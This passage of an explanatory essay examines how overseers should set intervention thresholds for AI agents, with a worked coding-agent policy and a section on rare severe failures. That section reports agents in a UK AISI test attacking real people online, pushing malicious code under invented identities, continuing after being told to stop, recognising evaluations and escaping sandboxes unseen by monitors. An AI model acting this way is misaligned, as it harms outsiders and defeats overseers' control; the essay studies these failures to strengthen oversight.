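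Luo, Bai and colleagues warn in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) that a cautious trigger can lead people to take over so much of a robot's activity that it learns little about the limits of its competence. If a robot's grip starts to slip and a person completes the lift, training that rewards the whole attempt will also reinforce the bad grip. Luo and colleagues recommend recording who was in control at each moment. They also describe a robot-training method that sets its thresholds from an intervention budget. Such a budget is useful as a maximum, but an overseer required to use all of it would interrupt safer and safer work as the agent improved.

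### Whose judgement to fit

People may disagree about when someone should have stepped in, so an alarm threshold tuned to one experienced person's labels may not match another's judgment. Modgil tested this by having three trained annotators label the 56 actions of one coding run, using the same written instructions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions as needing intervention, and the three never all marked the same action. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.047, and researchers usually want at least 0.667.

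Two of the annotators marked the same action six times in all, while random choices would have produced about four or five matches. They also disagreed about what the overseer should do. One mostly wanted the agent to explain what it was unsure about, while another mostly wanted it to reconsider its approach. An alarm tuned to the annotator who marked 15 actions would fire two and a half times as often as one tuned to the annotator who marked six.

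This is only one run, and the measure may be too strict, since it counts marks on neighbouring actions as disagreement. People may agree more when progress is easy to see. *Q-OIL* found that robots had been making less progress than usual just before people took over, so those supervisors were responding to a real slowdown. Even so, a threshold fitted to one person's judgement of a coding run is unreliable.

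Outcomes are a better target. The agent in Modgil's run eventually fixed the bug without help, so none of the 29 marks identified an intervention it needed to succeed, though some might have saved time. A company can measure outcomes with branching experiments like Zhang and colleagues', or by randomly assigning thresholds to tasks, as the transfusion trials did with patients. Outcomes are noisy too, so the company would need to repeat each comparison. It would also need a measure of success that includes everything it cares about.

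### A policy for a coding agent

The developer who asks an agent to move a program to another database library can combine the rules. The numbers below continue the earlier examples, and she would have to replace them with her own. She first sorts the agent's actions.

| Action | L | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files and running tests in a separate copy of the program | 1 | The agent goes ahead, and the developer reviews about 16 changes at a time |
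| Changing shared settings or a test database | 10 | The agent saves a copy, goes ahead and notifies her |
| Deleting live data or publishing the new version | 100 | The agent finds a reversible alternative or asks her |

The agent first makes the forecast of failing tests described earlier, and a program compares the results with it. The program adds 1 to a running total for every step with an unexpected failure, subtracts 0.5 for every step, and never lets the total fall below zero. After a single step with an unexpected failure, one step without any brings the total back to zero. Four steps in a row with unexpected failures bring it from zero to 2, which raises an alarm.

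When the alarm goes off, the developer should check the run before deciding whether to stop it. Suppose 30% of past runs that reached this point failed when left alone. For edits in a separate copy, checking is worthwhile when the risk of failure is between 5% and 44%, so she should read the changes. Suppose her check catches 80% of failing runs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If she finds a fault, the risk rises to 77%, and she should step in. If she finds nothing, it falls to 9%, below the 17% threshold for intervening, so she should let the agent continue.

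If she steps in, she restores the last saved version and tells the agent which check failed. She then resets the running total to 1, half the limit, so that a persistent fault will trigger the next alarm sooner. She gives no further instructions until the agent has had the steps it needs to respond, unless it proposes something irreversible.

With a new agent or model version, she checks every run, even without an alarm. After about 60 unaided successes in a row, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of runs fail, and can then rely on the alarms. If one run fails, she needs about 93 runs in total to be equally confident. She doesn't relax the rule for irreversible actions, because no ordinary track record could show that their risk is below 0.05%.

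Each week, the agent repeats a fixed set of tasks, and a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart tracks its failures. If the chart raises an alarm, the overseer investigates and, if the agent has changed, estimates the risks again. She rewrites the agent's standing instructions only when a measured habit, such as how often it asks questions, drifts outside its dead band, the range in which she makes no correction.

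Nobody has tested this combination. The developer can test part of it by letting isolated copies of some stopped runs continue. If most of them succeed, she is intervening too readily and should require stronger evidence of a fault. If many runs fail without raising an alarm, the limit of 2 is too high or the program is monitoring the wrong signs.

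## Rare, severe and deliberate failures

An overseer could accept that interventions often spoil good work and still prefer to step in often, because spoiled work wastes hours and a severe failure can do far more damage. Even the least harmful version of Vasudev and colleagues' critic made MiniMax-M2.1 lose about one success for every four research questions. If it had also reliably prevented a disaster as bad as losing 1,000 successes, it would have done more good than harm as long as the disaster would otherwise have happened more than once in about 4,000 tasks.

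This argument for frequent intervention has three premises: some failures are irreversible, those failures are too rare to appear in a pilot, and an agent may act against its overseer's wishes. Each premise is a reason to distrust an intervention threshold estimated from average success rates.

### Failures that nobody can undo

An average recovery rate doesn't show when the recoveries happened. An overseer can rescue a task hours after an agent damages a file that has a backup, but if the agent deletes the only copy, her chance of rescuing the task falls from near certainty just before the deletion to zero just after. A 60% recovery rate measured on repairable mistakes is therefore little help in predicting whether she would stop such a deletion in time.

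Irreversible failures also prevent an overseer from learning as she goes. The overseer in an earlier example left an agent alone until it failed once, then began to intervene. That is sensible when the first failure wastes an hour, but not when it destroys customer records.

Actions that look safe individually can also add up to a large risk. If an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, an agent that takes it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The severity-weighted threshold treats one loss of 1,000 as equal to 1,000 losses of 1. A company that could survive the small losses but not the large one should give the large one more weight than its monetary value.

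### Failures too rare for a pilot

A 50-task pilot without a severe failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 5.8% per task. In the earlier example, the overseer's threshold for a loss of 100 was 0.2%, so the true risk could be almost 30 times the threshold. Showing that the risk is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 tasks without a severe failure.

Severe failures can also be common in one setting and almost absent in others. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and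 used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The average rate of 8% is a poor estimate for any single model. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in 44 runs combined, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of 6%.

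These figures don't estimate the risk from an ordinary coding agent, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. But that fault was accidental, and a pilot misses any accident that doesn't happen while it is running.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. The search found four, including one that an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low estimate of the risk, because the search covered many kinds of run in which the models had no opportunity to break into outside systems. All four incidents occurred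 in Anthropic tests built by one partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet although their instructions had stated that they had no access.

### Agents that act against the overseer's wishes

The break-even formula assumes that an agent fails equally often regardless of who is watching and what they would object to. This is reasonable when the agent misreads a request, but less so when it pursues its task in ways its overseer would reject, because such an agent may work around an objection. An agent can misbehave deliberately in this sense without wishing to do harm. AISI concluded, for example, that the agents in its incident were trying to complete the exercise.

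Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how the model responded to evidence that it should stop. They recreated the incident in a simulation that started just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continued, adding that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

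An overseer who corrects an agent in words may therefore stop fewer severe failures than one who blocks the action. The comparison is imperfect, because the order appeared in the model's summary, and a direct instruction from a user might work better.

Asking the agent about its plans may not help either. Six of the seven models in this experiment often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. An overseer who paused such an agent to question it could be reassured by a correct answer and let it continue.

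### When an agent may recognise a test

A company that estimates the risk of deliberate failure from tests has to assume that the agent behaves similarly in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its findings, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), is that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

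Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be about 0.3%. If it never suspects one in real use, the actual rate will be 5%, about 17 times as high. Looking only at the test runs where it suspects nothing would help, but 1,000 tests would include just 40 of them, with about two failures. The tasks in those 40 runs might also be unusual, since they are the ones that did not make the agent suspicious.

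The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test, since a model can consider that possibility and act no differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more direct measure from Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's internal signs of suspecting a test to a choice it made. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

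Test awareness can bias a measured failure rate in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues ran into both problems when they tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which rarely did, so the researchers could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs and stated in 89% that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate may overstate how often it would do this in real use.

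An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem if it also arises outside tests. A high-stakes task may look like a test wherever it occurs, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that results can still be representative if the same tasks arise in real use. That argument does not cover suspicion caused by an artificial-looking environment. Finding no misbehaviour is also inconclusive. Two other Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but AISI said this was not enough to conclude that they never would.

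*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers restrict their safety claims when a model behaves differently in tests it recognises than in deployment. An overseer applying this would use a measured failure rate to set thresholds for ordinary mistakes, which she can keep measuring during real work, but not to justify letting an agent take an irreversible action unsupervised.

### What would stop a severe failure

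It follows from the three premises that nobody can set a reliable threshold for severe failures from average results, but not that intervening more often would prevent those failures. In the opening calculation, using the critic was worthwhile only on the assumption that it prevented disasters, but Vasudev and colleagues trained it to predict failed tasks. A person who corrects hundreds of ordinary steps may also miss the dangerous one because of approval fatigue.

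A few reliable acts limited the damage in AISI's incident. The maintainer refused one code change. A member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's staff then ended all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual outgoing traffic. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. It also wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

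AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Before resuming them, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes these changes and sets out the principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. These measures rely on limiting what an agent can reach and intervening dependably when it tries to exceed those limits, without requiring anyone to correct its ordinary work more often.

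Unlike human intervention, a limit on what an agent can reach works without an estimate of how likely the agent is to misbehave, and it is not affected by fatigue. It may also be the only option when an agent acts faster than a person can follow. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that preventing failures requires either limits defined in advance or immediate human judgement, and that some systems are too fast or too poorly understood for immediate human judgement.

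Some evidence suggests that obstacles work. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers rather than harm to the target. But a more capable agent might get past the same barriers. Limits can also fail without anyone noticing, as they did in Anthropic's tests, where the models were supposed to have no internet access. A company should therefore test each limit before relying on it, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the agent's environment.

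Some harm happens because nobody intervenes. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped an agent but nobody did, what was missing was usually the technical means to stop it. These findings support giving overseers a working way to stop agents, but they don't show that more stops would be better overall, because a list of harmful incidents leaves out the runs that were going well and that people stopped needlessly.

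### Harm built from harmless steps

One weakness in the case for guarding only a few severe actions is that an agent can cause a severe failure through steps that would each pass inspection. Looking up a software maintainer, opening an account and commenting on a proposed code change are each harmless. A reviewer who saw only the last step might approve it.

Järviniemi and colleagues divided the simulated attacks into five stages. The first two had no effect outside the exercise. All eight models, including two that never tried to deliver malicious code, often investigated an outside party. An overseer who stepped in at the first stage would therefore have interrupted many runs that were not going to end in an attack. She could instead have let the first two stages pass and blocked the creation of a false identity, the first step with an outside effect. The point to block is therefore the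 agent's first effect on someone outside its task, which may come well before the action that does the damage.

A monitor has several chances to notice an attack that takes several steps. With an independent 20% chance of recognising each of five steps as part of an attack, it would catch 67% of attacks. But the chances may not be independent. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated, and a monitor that accepts such an argument once may accept it at every step. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's view that its monitor would probably have missed a related incident for this reason.

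AISI's December tests provide evidence on both sides. In the simulated sandbox with the weakest protection, where the monitor saw only actions, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. But 凤凰网 also reports that the monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. Long sequences may therefore be easier to detect than the argument about harmless steps suggests, at least when the task forces the agent to do something conspicuous.

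Watching each run separately can also miss harm that several agents cause together. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and materials that the first had left behind. A company would need to review related runs together and, when it stops one, stop them all.

This requires checking sequences of actions often, but not necessarily intervening often. The exception is an agent whose ordinary work consists largely of actions that could have severe consequences, such as sending payments or changing live systems. Nearly every step would then need a dependable check. If a company's reviewers cannot provide that, it should limit the agent's access or not use it for that work.

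### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as appropriate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it safely.

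The article does not set an intervention rate or a frequency for checks. Its closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. This requires a check on every decision of one severe kind, but it does not require the reviewers to reject any particular share of the matches. A company could therefore meet the duty with few interventions if its overseers were able to step in when necessary, and many overrides would not prove that its oversight worked.

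Many agents may fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is covered by certain product-safety laws or intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The agent that moves a program to another database library would probably not meet either criterion. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

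The duty does not yet apply, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. When it takes effect, companies will still have to work out what it means for agents. Perez objects that the requirement for a stop button is rarely detailed enough to establish who may use it, when, or what counts as a safe state.
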